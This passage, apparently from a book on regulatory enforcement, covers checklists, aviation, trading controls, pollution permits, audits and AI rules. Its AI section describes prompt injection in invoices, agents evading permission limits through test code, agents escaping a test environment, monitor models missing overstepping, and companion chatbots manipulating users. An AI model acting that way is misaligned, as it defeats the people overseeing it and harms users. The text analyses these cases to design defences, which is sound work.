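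The 2009 study may also overstate the checklist's effect. It had no control group, and the hospitals knew that researchers were counting complications. At one hospital in a high-income country, staff already took all six safety steps with 94% of patients, and that figure did not change, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Better teamwork could explain the fall, since the checklist also made staff introduce themselves and discuss the case. But staff may have taken more care during the study, or the fall may have been due to chance.

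Ontario's results are hard to reconcile with a halving of deaths but compatible with a smaller benefit, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase. A later trial in two Norwegian hospitals, with a sample of 4,475, introduced the checklist to surgical specialties in random order and found fewer complications. But the trial left out the 25.6% of checklist operations in which staff did not comply, which *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, identifies as a likely source of bias. The checklist probably helps somewhat when teams carry out the checks, but there is little evidence that requiring hospitals to report their use of it is enough.

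### Cockpit controls and cockpit talk

During the Second World War, American pilots sometimes landed safely and then retracted the wheels when they meant to raise the wing flaps, dropping the aircraft onto its belly. In 1943, Alphonse Chapanis, a psychologist working for the Army Air Forces, noticed that the two controls looked alike and sat side by side in the aircraft where this kept happening. He attached a small wheel to one control and a wedge to the other so pilots could tell them apart by touch. In 1947, Paul Fitts and Richard Jones analysed 460 accounts of errors with cockpit controls and found that the pilot had mistaken one control for another in about half of them.

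The US federal regulation *Cockpit control knob shape* (14 CFR 25.781) sets the shapes of certain control knobs in large passenger aircraft. It dates from 1964 and refers to a drawing in which the landing-gear knob resembles a wheel and the flap knob resembles a section of wing. Knobs must match the general shapes in the drawing but not the exact sizes. A manufacturer seeking approval of a new design must show the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that the knobs comply. Approval covers every aircraft built to that design, regardless of how alert its pilots are.

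The position of controls also affects safety. In 1980, the National Transportation Safety Board found that accidental landing gear retractions in light aircraft were concentrated in two Beechcraft models, whose gear and flap controls were arranged differently from those in most other aircraft.

The FAA used to have a similar rule on knob shapes for small aircraft (*Cockpit control knob shape*, Code of Federal Regulations, 2002). In 2017 it replaced the rule with a general requirement that designs minimise crew errors. The new requirement lets manufacturers try new layouts, but compliance is harder to check. An inspector can compare a knob with a drawing in a minute, but judging whether a whole system minimises errors requires expertise and full information from the manufacturer, which the FAA did not have when it approved the Boeing 737 MAX.

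The ban on non-essential talk followed a 1974 crash at Charlotte, North Carolina, that killed more than 70 people. The Eastern Air Lines crew had been chatting about politics and used cars as they approached the airport in fog. In 1981, the FAA adopted 14 CFR 121.542, often called the sterile cockpit rule. During taxi, take-off and landing, and in all other flight below 10,000 feet except cruise, airline crews may do only what safe operation requires. The rule specifically bars meals and non-essential conversation.

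Compliance with this rule depends mostly on the two pilots, who are alone in the cockpit. The cockpit voice recorder can reveal a breach, but investigators normally listen to it only after an accident or serious incident, and the FAA may not use the recording to fine pilots or take away their licences. In 2009, the pilots of a Colgan Air flight chatted during their approach to Buffalo, shortly before a crash that killed 50 people. The safety board listed their breach of the rule as a contributing factor. A rule about conversation doesn't help pilots who forget it, unlike a well-shaped knob, which helps them even when they are distracted.

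### Checking orders before they reach the exchange

Brokers used to let some customers' computers send orders straight to stock exchanges without any checks. The SEC ended this in November 2010 with Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. A broker must have controls reasonably designed to block an order that looks like a mistake or a duplicate, or that would take the customer or the broker past a preset limit. The rule also covers the broker's own trading. The broker must describe its controls in writing and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

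The first enforcement case was against Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), in late July 2012 Knight was installing new software on eight servers that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A technician missed one server, which still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That code originally stopped sending orders once a customer had all the shares requested, but Knight accidentally disabled this safeguard when it changed the software in 2005, and never retested the old code.

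On 1 August, new orders activated the old code on the eighth server. The server received 212 customer orders and kept sending trades for them after those orders had been filled. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions.

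Knight's system sent staff 97 e-mails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. After trading went wrong, staff tried to fix it by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old code on those servers too.

Knight had a $2 million cap on the account where the unwanted shares built up. The cap could have helped, but Knight had not connected it to the system that sent orders. Staff had to watch the positions on a screen that didn't show the limits or give automatic alerts.

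A rough calculation suggests that a connected limit could have prevented most of Knight's loss. Knight's two unwanted positions came to $6.65 billion, so they grew by almost $2.5 million a second on average. At that rate, the $2 million cap would have stopped trading in about a second. Such a low cap might also have blocked legitimate trades, because the account held other positions. But a $200 million cap would have taken effect after about 80 seconds. If Knight had lost the same proportion of that smaller position, it would have lost about $14 million.

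Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013). The penalty was small compared with the $460 million Knight had already lost, so the firm had a strong financial reason to prevent the accident even without the rule. But its staff did not notice the danger in time. An automatic limit would have worked even if nobody had understood what was happening.

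The case also shows how a company can carry out compliance procedures without properly checking its controls. Knight's compliance staff had listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but did not consider what would happen if the order-sending system itself failed. The chief executive then certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, without noticing that this was different from certifying that its controls complied.

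### Limits on what leaves the pipe

The US Clean Water Act of 1972 forbids factories to discharge pollutants from a pipe into protected waters without a permit. The permit sets limits for particular pollutants, based on what available treatment can achieve, with stricter limits if those would not protect the river. A company that exceeds a limit breaks the law even if its staff were careful, and may have to pay more than $60,000 a day for each violation. It must sample its own wastewater and report the results, often every month. The reports are public, and people affected by the pollution can sue if the government does not act.

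The choice of what to measure can determine whether a permit works. Suppose a factory discharges 5,000 cubic metres of water a day containing 20 milligrams of zinc per litre, or 100 kilograms of zinc a day. The factory could meet a limit of 10 milligrams per litre without removing any zinc, by mixing in 5,000 cubic metres of clean water each day. The river would still receive 100 kilograms a day. American permits therefore generally limit the weight of a pollutant, and often its concentration as well.

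Periodic samples can also miss pollution between tests. Eric Zou (2021) studied American air monitors that ran one day in six, on a schedule the government published in advance. Satellite data showed that particle pollution near these monitors was about 1.6% higher on the days when they were off. This small difference suggests that some polluters, or local officials who can influence them, pay attention to the schedule.

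Continuous monitoring removes that opportunity. Since the 1990s, most large coal-fired power plants in the United States have had to measure the sulphur dioxide in their chimneys around the clock and report hourly figures. Each plant needs an allowance for every ton it emits. If a monitor breaks down, the plant must fill the gap with estimates that become less favourable to the company as more data go missing. This gives the company a reason to repair its monitors quickly, whatever it thinks of the rule.

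### Harm that the rule does not measure

Companies can also comply with a limit by moving the harm elsewhere. In the 1970s, many American power plants met local air-quality standards by building taller chimneys, which sent the sulphur to other states. Matthew Gibson (2019) found that factories under stricter air-pollution rules released more pollution into water relative to air. Measuring only air pollution would therefore overestimate the benefit of the rules.

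Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that recognised when a car was undergoing an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. In normal driving, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The company admitted this to American regulators in 2015, after independent researchers had tested cars on the road.

Failures of consent forms are harder to notice, because a signature is easy to collect and shows little about what the patient understood. Barrie Cassileth and colleagues (1980) questioned 200 cancer patients within a day of their signing consent forms. Only 60% understood the purpose and nature of the treatment, only 55% could correctly name even one major risk, and only 40% had read the form carefully. Disclosing a conflict of interest can make an adviser exaggerate more, whereas consent forms fail because many patients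 do not take in the information. The Supreme Court warned in *Montgomery* that routinely demanding a signature does not fulfil the doctor's duty. Hospitals that fear lawsuits still have a reason to list more risks on the form, which makes patients even less likely to read it.

Enforcers can reduce these problems by checking something closer to the harm the rule is meant to prevent. A nurse can ask patients to explain the operation in their own words, and a hospital can compare its checklist records with video of a few operations. Since 2017, the EU has required new car models to pass an emissions test on the road as well as in the laboratory. These checks cost more than counting signatures or reading a company's own reports, so hospitals and regulators have to decide which risks are serious enough to justify them.

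## Interface rules for AI systems

The EU, California, New York and China have adopted interface rules for chatbots since 2024. An official does not need to know how the model works to check whether a chatbot displayed a notice or referred someone to a crisis line. Fewer laws cover AI agents that spend money or change files, so most limits on agents come from the companies that use them.

### Telling people they are talking to a machine

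Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people are told they are dealing with AI. A provider is roughly the company that develops a system and puts its own name on it. According to the European Commission's *Article 50*, the notice must be clear and come no later than the first interaction. The provider can omit the notice if a reasonably well-informed and observant person would find it obvious that they are dealing with AI. A voice agent that phones customers to rearrange a delivery therefore needs a notice, but a chatbot on a well-known AI company's website probably does not.

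The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Open-source systems are not exempt, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026). National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement and can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. The Commission has published guidelines on Article 50, but as Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) notes, only the Act is binding.

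Labels on AI-written text are supposed to help people decide how far to trust it. Gallegos and colleagues tested how such labels affect persuasion in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025). They showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an AI model had written it, some were told that a human expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages shifted opinions by an average of 9.74 percentage points. The labels made no significant difference to that shift, even though about 95% of the people who saw one believed it.

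Labels do affect how much comfort people take from a message. *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (Rubin and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants, who found AI-written replies more empathic and supportive when they thought a human had written them. Disclosure may therefore do more to stop companies from passing off a machine as a caring person than to protect people from a persuasive machine.

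Neither experiment followed people who had talked to a chatbot for months. The widower who talks to his assistant every evening knows that it is a machine, so the disclosure Article 50 requires probably gives him no new information.

### Chatbots and vulnerable users

California and New York first focused on suicide. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) bars companies from offering a companion chatbot unless they maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and companies must publish its details. The law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. That could include a general-purpose assistant, but not Ruth's pharmacy assistant if it only does customer service.

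The New York State Legislature's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) similarly requires reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to help. Its *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) requires a notice that the user is not talking to a human. The notice is required at the start of an interaction (though no more than once a day) and at least every three hours during continued use. Users cannot sue under the law themselves, according to Mondaq's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

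A referral may not be enough, since OpenAI says ChatGPT repeatedly directed Adam Raine to seek help. From July 2027, companies must also report to California how many referrals their chatbots made, but that number will not measure how many people in danger the chatbots missed.

California went further in September 2026 with SB 1119, which legislators named Adam's Law after Raine. OpenAI publicly supported the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* explains that the new law replaces the earlier law's rules for known minors. Companies must determine users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. By default, children will be able to use a chatbot for at most one hour at a time and two hours a day. They will get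 no push notifications by default, and the chatbot's memory of past conversations will be restricted. Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to be conscious, flattering a child excessively or discouraging breaks.

China's rules on human-like AI services cover adults' emotional dependence too. According to City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese translation of the full text, companies may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives. If any user shows clear signs of suicide or self-harm, the company must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. The rules exclude work assistants and customer service that involve no continuing emotional interaction, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

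| Law | In force | Reminders and time limits | Who can act against the company | Penalty or damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | 5 November 2025 | Notice to all users at the start and every three hours | State attorney general | Up to $15,000 a day |
| California's SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Reminder to known minors every three hours | People injured by a violation | $1,000 per violation, or actual damages if higher |
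| China's interim measures | 15 July 2026 | Reminder to all users for every two hours of continuous use | Cyberspace regulator and other agencies | Fines up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000); orders to stop the service |
| California's Adam's Law | 1 January 2027; most duties from 1 July 2027 | Periodic notices to children, plus default time limits | Public prosecutors, and children who suffer actual harm | Up to $15,000 per affected child for intentional violations |

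The widower's two-hour conversations are too short to trigger New York's three-hour reminder, and California's reminders don't apply to adults. China's rules would require one only if he talked for more than two hours. None of these reminders would change the advice he receives about his sister's dinner.

Other parts of China's rules come closer to addressing that problem. They prohibit companies from making it a goal of their service to replace social contact or encourage dependence. Companies also may not cater to users so excessively that it makes them dependent and damages their real relationships. These provisions could apply to a company that trained its assistant to keep lonely people talking. But to prove such a goal, an official would have to examine training records and internal messages, which is much harder than checking for a pop-up.

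It is easier to check whether users can leave. China requires companies to stop the service promptly when a user asks to exit, and forbids them to obstruct the exit by continuing the conversation. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps. In more than a third, the chatbot replied manipulatively, for example by making the user feel guilty. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. An inspector could test for such replies by saying goodbye to the chatbot a few hundred times.

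The case for regular reminders is weaker. In *Reminders that Chatbots Are Not Human Are Risky* (2026), Laestadius and Campos-Castillo argue that users often already know they are talking to a machine, and that reminding a lonely or distressed person could make them feel worse. They base this argument on earlier research and did not test the new notices. Companies could test them by varying the wording and timing of reminders and measuring users' distress as well as the time they spend with the chatbot.

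### Having a person check the system

Article 14 of the AI Act concerns high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. Deployers must assign overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

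The EU postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. National authorities will enforce them, with the same maximum fines as for Article 50. Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where two qualified people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

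Recent experiments suggest that giving people the power to overrule an AI system does not ensure that they will correct its errors. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose job candidates with the help of a simulated AI system. Without AI, or with unbiased advice, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the system favoured one group, they did so too, in up to 90% of cases. This was an online exercise, and a recruiter who has to work with the new employee may take more care. But hiring is one of the uses for which Article 14 relies on human oversight.

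Expertise doesn't solve the problem either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had been trained to use AI. Half could consult correct AI advice, while the other half could consult advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Average diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second, so the doctors missed some errors that their training was supposed to help them catch. Because both groups had AI advice, the study does not show that doctors would have done better without it.

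The work that follows an objection also affects what reviewers do. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck et al., 2025) reports an experiment with 2,784 participants in which people who had to correct the AI errors they flagged were more likely to accept wrong suggestions. A bank could therefore weaken its own safeguard by making loan officers write a long explanation when they overrule the system but nothing when they agree with it.

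A deployer can find out whether its reviewers are paying attention by planting known errors in the work they check. Airports do this by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of real bags. If loan officers caught only 30 of 100 planted errors, the bank would know that their signatures were a poor safeguard, however much training they had received.

### Limits on an agent that pays invoices

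Once an AI system can act, a company can also restrict which actions it can take. Raji and Bashir's *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) identifies only one formal governance framework specifically for AI agents, a voluntary one that Singapore published in January 2026. Article 14 of the AI Act would not normally cover an agent that pays a company's bills, because the Act doesn't treat that use as high-risk.

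A 1972 computer security study for the US Air Force described a model for such limits, the reference monitor, a component that decides whether a program may take an action. *Aligning the model was never going to govern it*, an opinion piece in The Next Web, lists three conditions a reference monitor must meet: nobody can tamper with it, every action has to go through it, and it is small enough for people to verify completely. The article argues that a large AI model meets none of these conditions, so companies should put a separate program between the model and anything it uses.

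Suppose a furniture maker has an agent that reads suppliers' invoices and proposes payments. The agent has no bank password. A separate program holds the password and checks every proposal against rules the agent cannot edit. The program automatically makes payments of up to $2,000 each if the supplier is on an approved list and the invoice matches an order. Automatic payments may not exceed $3,000 a day to one supplier or $10,000 a day in total. The bookkeeper has to approve any other payment up to $20,000, and the program blocks anything larger.

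| What the agent proposes | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the usual timber supplier $1,400 for an order on file | Passes | It is within every limit |
| Pay the varnish supplier $1,800 twice in one day, for two orders | First passes, second waits | Together they exceed $3,000 |
| Pay a new supplier $300 | Waits | The supplier is not on the approved list |
| Pay $6,500 for a machine repair | Waits | It exceeds $2,000 |
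| Pay an invoice that the company has already paid | Blocked | It is a duplicate |
| Send a known supplier's payment to a new bank account | Blocked | Only staff may change account details, after phoning the supplier |
| Raise its own daily limit | Blocked | It has no permission to change the rules |

Suppose a criminal sends an invoice containing a hidden instruction to pay $1,900 into a new account. This is called prompt injection, and it works because a model receives its instructions and the documents it reads as the same kind of text. The agent may follow the hidden instruction, but the program will block the payment because the account number is wrong. It would also block the payment if the model had misread the number or learned to steal. The furniture maker can avoid the loss without knowing which of these happened or what the model's goals are.

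The program records each proposal, the rule it applied and the name of anyone who approved the payment. The stop function should cut off the program's access to the bank, because telling the agent to stop works only if the agent complies. If every automatic payment were fraudulent and nobody noticed for five days, the company could lose $50,000. That is a lot for a furniture maker, but the owner can choose a lower limit before giving the agent any work.

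These checks resemble the ones American brokers must apply before an order reaches an exchange. Both look for duplicates and excessive amounts, and both work only if the company connects the limit to the system it is meant to stop, which Knight Capital failed to do. But the broker's chief executive has to certify the controls every year, whereas the furniture maker could switch its limits off at any time. A program can also check less of an invoice than of a share order, because it can compare account numbers but can't tell whether the timber arrived rotten.

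### When the limits stop working

The first weak point is the bookkeeper. Suppose the company receives 200 invoices a week and 30 of them wait for approval. At four minutes each, checking those 30 takes two hours. If a nervous owner made all 200 wait, checking them would take more than 13 hours, and the bookkeeper would probably start approving invoices without reading them. Sending fewer invoices for approval can therefore make the process safer.

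Anthropic's *Claude Code Auto Mode* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of the agent's requests for permission. Most of these requests may be harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), also from Anthropic, found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Some of them may have replaced routine approval with closer attention to what the agent was doing, but by the time they interrupt, it may already have done something they can't undo.

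Anthropic's alternative has another AI model decide which actions to stop. This saves people from approving hundreds of harmless requests, but the second model can make mistakes too. In Anthropic's test on a small set of real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, it missed 17%. The second model is also not the small, fully verifiable program that the 1972 study described.

Open-ended tasks are harder to limit than payments. A programmer might let an agent edit files and run tests, but forbid it to run other programs. Because a test is itself a program, the agent could still run almost any code by writing it into a test. The user in Kolt's example, who asks an agent to make $1 million on a retail platform, would have even more trouble listing the permitted actions, because a list long enough to allow a good strategy would also allow many bad ones.

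*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes a partial solution called CaMeL. One model turns the user's request into a plan without seeing any untrusted documents. A second model reads the documents but cannot use any tools. Ordinary software then carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of information came from, and blocks uses that the security policy forbids. An invoice could therefore supply the amount to pay, but could not add a step to the plan. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test set, compared with 84% for a system without this protection. The protection doesn't help if the user's own request is harmful, or if the policy allows a payment that it should have blocked.

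The boundary itself can also fail, as it did when OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The furniture maker's program controls only the bank account it is connected to. If the agent can also read the owner's e-mail and finds a password for a second account, the $10,000 limit won't apply to payments from that account. The company has to keep such passwords out of the agent's reach, and someone has to keep looking for ways around the program that nobody foresaw when setting it up.

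## Licensing, audit and accident investigation

A duty or a limit does little if nobody notices a breach, and most people cannot inspect those who hold power over them the way the furniture maker can test its invoice agent's limits at any time. The saver in the annuity example never learns that a cheaper product existed, few of New York's negligently injured patients filed a claim, and surgical teams in Copenhagen recorded almost twice as many completed checks as researchers saw on video. Governments therefore assign outsiders to inspect those who hold power.

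### Permission before acting

Surgeons may not operate until a licensing body has accepted their training, so the body can stop unqualified people before they hurt a patient. But a licence becomes weaker evidence that a doctor is fit to practise as the years pass. In 1976, an English court convicted the family doctor Harold Shipman of forging prescriptions to feed his own addiction, and the General Medical Council let him keep practising. A public inquiry later estimated that he had murdered about 250 patients. Since 2012, British doctors have had to show every five years that they are still fit to practise. That review relies heavily on appraisals and feedback, so it might not have caught Shipman, whom many patients liked. Checking how many of his patients were dying would have been more likely to expose him.

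Drug regulators also decide what happens when they have too little evidence. Under a 1938 law, an American company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In September 1960, the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought the safety evidence was poor and kept asking for more, and each request restarted the 60-day period. She was still holding up the application in late 1961, when doctors abroad linked the drug to severe limb defects in babies. The drug harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide, but fewer than 20 known cases were American, and some of those mothers had taken trial tablets that Merrell gave to doctors.

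Before 1962, a new drug could go on sale unless the FDA objected, so Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer assigned to thalidomide, had to keep finding reasons to object. That year, Congress required companies to get FDA approval before selling a new drug and to show in controlled studies that it worked. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the number of new drugs then fell by more than half. Critics answer that the decline began before the law and that some of the missing drugs would have been useless. Peltzman's worry is still serious, because a reviewer who approves a dangerous drug faces a scandal, while patients who die waiting for a good one rarely know it existed.

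### Aviation regulation from 1926 to 1958

According to the FAA's own history, fatal accidents were routine in the early 1920s, and industry leaders wanted federal safety standards because they believed aviation could not reach its commercial potential without them. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 required the Department of Commerce to license pilots, certify aircraft, enforce traffic rules and promote the industry. The department also investigated crashes, including those that its own rules might have prevented.

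Two crashes damaged confidence in this arrangement. One in 1931 killed Knute Rockne, a famous football coach, and one in 1935 killed Senator Bronson Cutting. In 1938, Congress moved aviation to a new authority and gave accident investigation to a separate three-member Air Safety Board. This separation ended two years later, when President Roosevelt reorganised the authority and a new Civil Aeronautics Board took over investigations along with safety rules and airline fares.

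On 30 June 1956, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. The airspace was uncongested, and both crews were flying under visual rules, which made them responsible for seeing and avoiding other aircraft. This was a poor substitute for a controller who could follow both aircraft. US air traffic had more than doubled since the Second World War, but the government had done little to reduce the risk of collisions.

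FAA's *Recognizing 67 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety* describes two more collisions in the spring of 1958, each between a civil and a military aircraft. That August, Congress created the Federal Aviation Agency, which became the Federal Aviation Administration in 1967. The new agency managed the airspace and certified pilots and aircraft, while the Civil Aeronautics Board continued to investigate accidents.

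### Investigators who do not assign blame

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took over accident investigations in 1967. It still depended on the Department of Transportation for administration, and that department included the FAA, which the board investigated.

The NTSB could do little about the DC-10's cargo doors when the FAA disagreed with it. In June 1972, a cargo door blew off a DC-10 over Ontario, and part of the cabin floor collapsed onto the control cables. The crew managed to land. The NTSB recommended changes to the door and the floor, but the FAA's administrator let the manufacturer fix the doors voluntarily instead of ordering it to. In March 1974, a door blew off a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, and all 346 people on board died. The manufacturer's records wrongly showed that it had modified that door.

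Congress made the board fully independent later that year. The NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board* quotes the reasoning that no agency can investigate properly unless it is "totally separate and independent" from the others. According to TR News, a transport research magazine, the president nominates the board's five members and the Senate confirms them for fixed five-year terms. But the board cannot ground an aircraft, write a safety rule or fine an airline for an unsafe practice. It mainly issues recommendations, which the FAA may reject.

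The law also bars courts from admitting the board's accident reports as evidence in damages suits. A mechanic who expects his account to cost his employer millions has a reason to say little, but the next crew to fly that type of aircraft needs to know what he did. Investigators also ask a broader question than courts, which decide whether the pilot was careless. An investigator can conclude that he was and that the two levers should never have looked alike. The rule disadvantages bereaved families, who cannot use the board's conclusions against the airline, although they can use much of the factual evidence.

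### Reports from pilots

Investigators learn only from accidents, which are rare and far outnumbered by near misses. In December 1974, a TWA flight approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a hill, killing all 92 people on board. A United crew had nearly made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. The pilots' association AOPA traces the national reporting programme to a 1974 crash investigation that found poor information sharing.

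The FAA started a programme in 1975 for pilots to report mistakes, but they were reporting to the agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which has no power over pilots, to receive the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976.

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes a system in which pilots, controllers, mechanics, cabin crew or anyone else can report a hazard or a mistake to NASA. NASA removes everything that could identify the people involved, sends the reporter's name back as a receipt and keeps no copy of it. It passes urgent warnings to the FAA without names. The FAA promises not to ask for the reports or use them to punish anyone. Reports of crimes and accidents are exceptions, and NASA forwards them with names attached.

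People who report a mistake also get limited protection if the FAA learns of it in some other way. Suppose a co-pilot mishears an instruction and climbs 1,000 feet too high, and a controller reports it. The FAA can still find that the co-pilot broke the rules, but it will not fine him or suspend his licence if he proves that he sent NASA a report within ten days, the mistake was inadvertent, and the FAA has not found him in violation in the previous five years. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or cases that reveal a lack of competence.

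In 1979, the FAA moved to narrow the original immunity, and opponents told a congressional hearing that the agency would learn less. But reports kept coming, and Boldmethod, a flight-training website, puts the total at more than 1.5 million. That figure doesn't show how many accidents the reports prevented. The reports can reveal that a hazard exists, but they cannot show how common a mistake is, because some pilots file mainly to protect their licences.

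### The Boeing 737 MAX

All these institutions were in place when the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017. The aircraft had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS that moved part of the tail to bring the nose down. The software used only one of the aircraft's two sensors for the angle of the oncoming air.

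MCAS could originally move the tail surface by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. During test flights in 2016, Boeing raised this to 2.5 degrees and let the software act at low speeds too. Important parts of the FAA did not learn of the change. The group that decided what pilots had to be taught thought MCAS worked only in rare high-speed conditions and agreed to leave it out of the pilots' manual.

The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing, as American law allows. About 1,500 Boeing employees checked designs on the FAA's behalf, and an FAA office of fewer than 50 people oversaw them. Boeing paid these employees and controlled their careers. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents said they perceived undue pressure.

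On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the pilots, whose manual did not mention the system, could not work out why. All 189 people on board died. The FAA told airlines how to respond to the fault. In December, its analysis estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, but the agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in March 2019 after a similar failure, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after most other countries had done so.

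Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and agreed to pay $2.5 billion, mostly as compensation to airlines. Prosecutors charged only one of the pilots, whom a jury later acquitted. Deception does not fully explain what the FAA missed, because engineers at Boeing also knew about the stronger version of MCAS and some FAA staff had seen parts of the design. A regulator with more of its own engineers on the project would have had a better chance of connecting this information.

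There are reasons for the FAA to keep delegating some certification work to manufacturers. Its acting head told Congress in 2019 that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Airline travel had also become much safer during decades of delegation. Congress kept the system in 2020 but tightened it. The FAA must now approve each manufacturer employee who acts for it, and manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information. Managers may not interfere with the work of the employees who act for the FAA, although Boeing still pays those on its staff.

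### Enron and its auditor

Companies usually pay their own auditors. The Houston energy company Enron inflated its profits and hid debts in off-the-books partnerships, some run by its own chief financial officer. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved the accounts every year. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work.

Andersen's auditors proposed $51 million of corrections to Enron's accounts for 1997, a year in which Enron reported a profit of $105 million. Enron refused, and Andersen approved the accounts anyway on the ground that the amount was immaterial. In early 2001, Enron complained about Carl Bass, an Andersen accounting expert who had objected to some of Enron's methods, and Andersen took him off Enron matters. That November, Enron cut its reported profits since 1997 by almost $600 million, and it filed for bankruptcy within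 a month.

The Enron scandal weakened the case for relying on big accounting firms to protect their reputations. Enron provided less than 1% of the worldwide revenue of its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which was more than $9 billion. But the partner in charge of the audit worked almost entirely for Enron, so losing that client would have hurt him far more than the firm. Andersen staff destroyed Enron documents as the SEC began to investigate, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because of faulty jury instructions, but by then Andersen had lost its clients and almost all its staff.

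The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 created a board to register, inspect and discipline the auditors of public companies. The audited companies fund the board through a compulsory fee, so an auditor cannot threaten to withdraw its funding. The Act also bars auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit, makes independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor, and requires the lead audit partner to change every five years.

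The Act did not change who pays for the audit. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) notes that three former SEC chairmen supported making companies change audit firms regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. In 2023, the board's inspectors found that auditors had signed off without enough evidence in 46% of the audits reviewed. Inspectors tend to pick riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Inspection also works badly if auditors know which audits will be inspected. KPMG, another large firm, hired people from the board and obtained confidential lists of planned inspections. It paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

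### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested what happens when the audited company no longer chooses or pays the auditor. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat had required highly polluting factories to hire a certified auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure the pollution. The rules looked strict because auditors had to be recertified every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports.

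An audit cost about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), but a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently skipping some measurements. The state regulator distrusted the reports and barely read them. Factory owners asked a court to abolish the audits because the regulator did nothing with the reports, but the owners lost.

The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned about half to a new system, which ran for two years.

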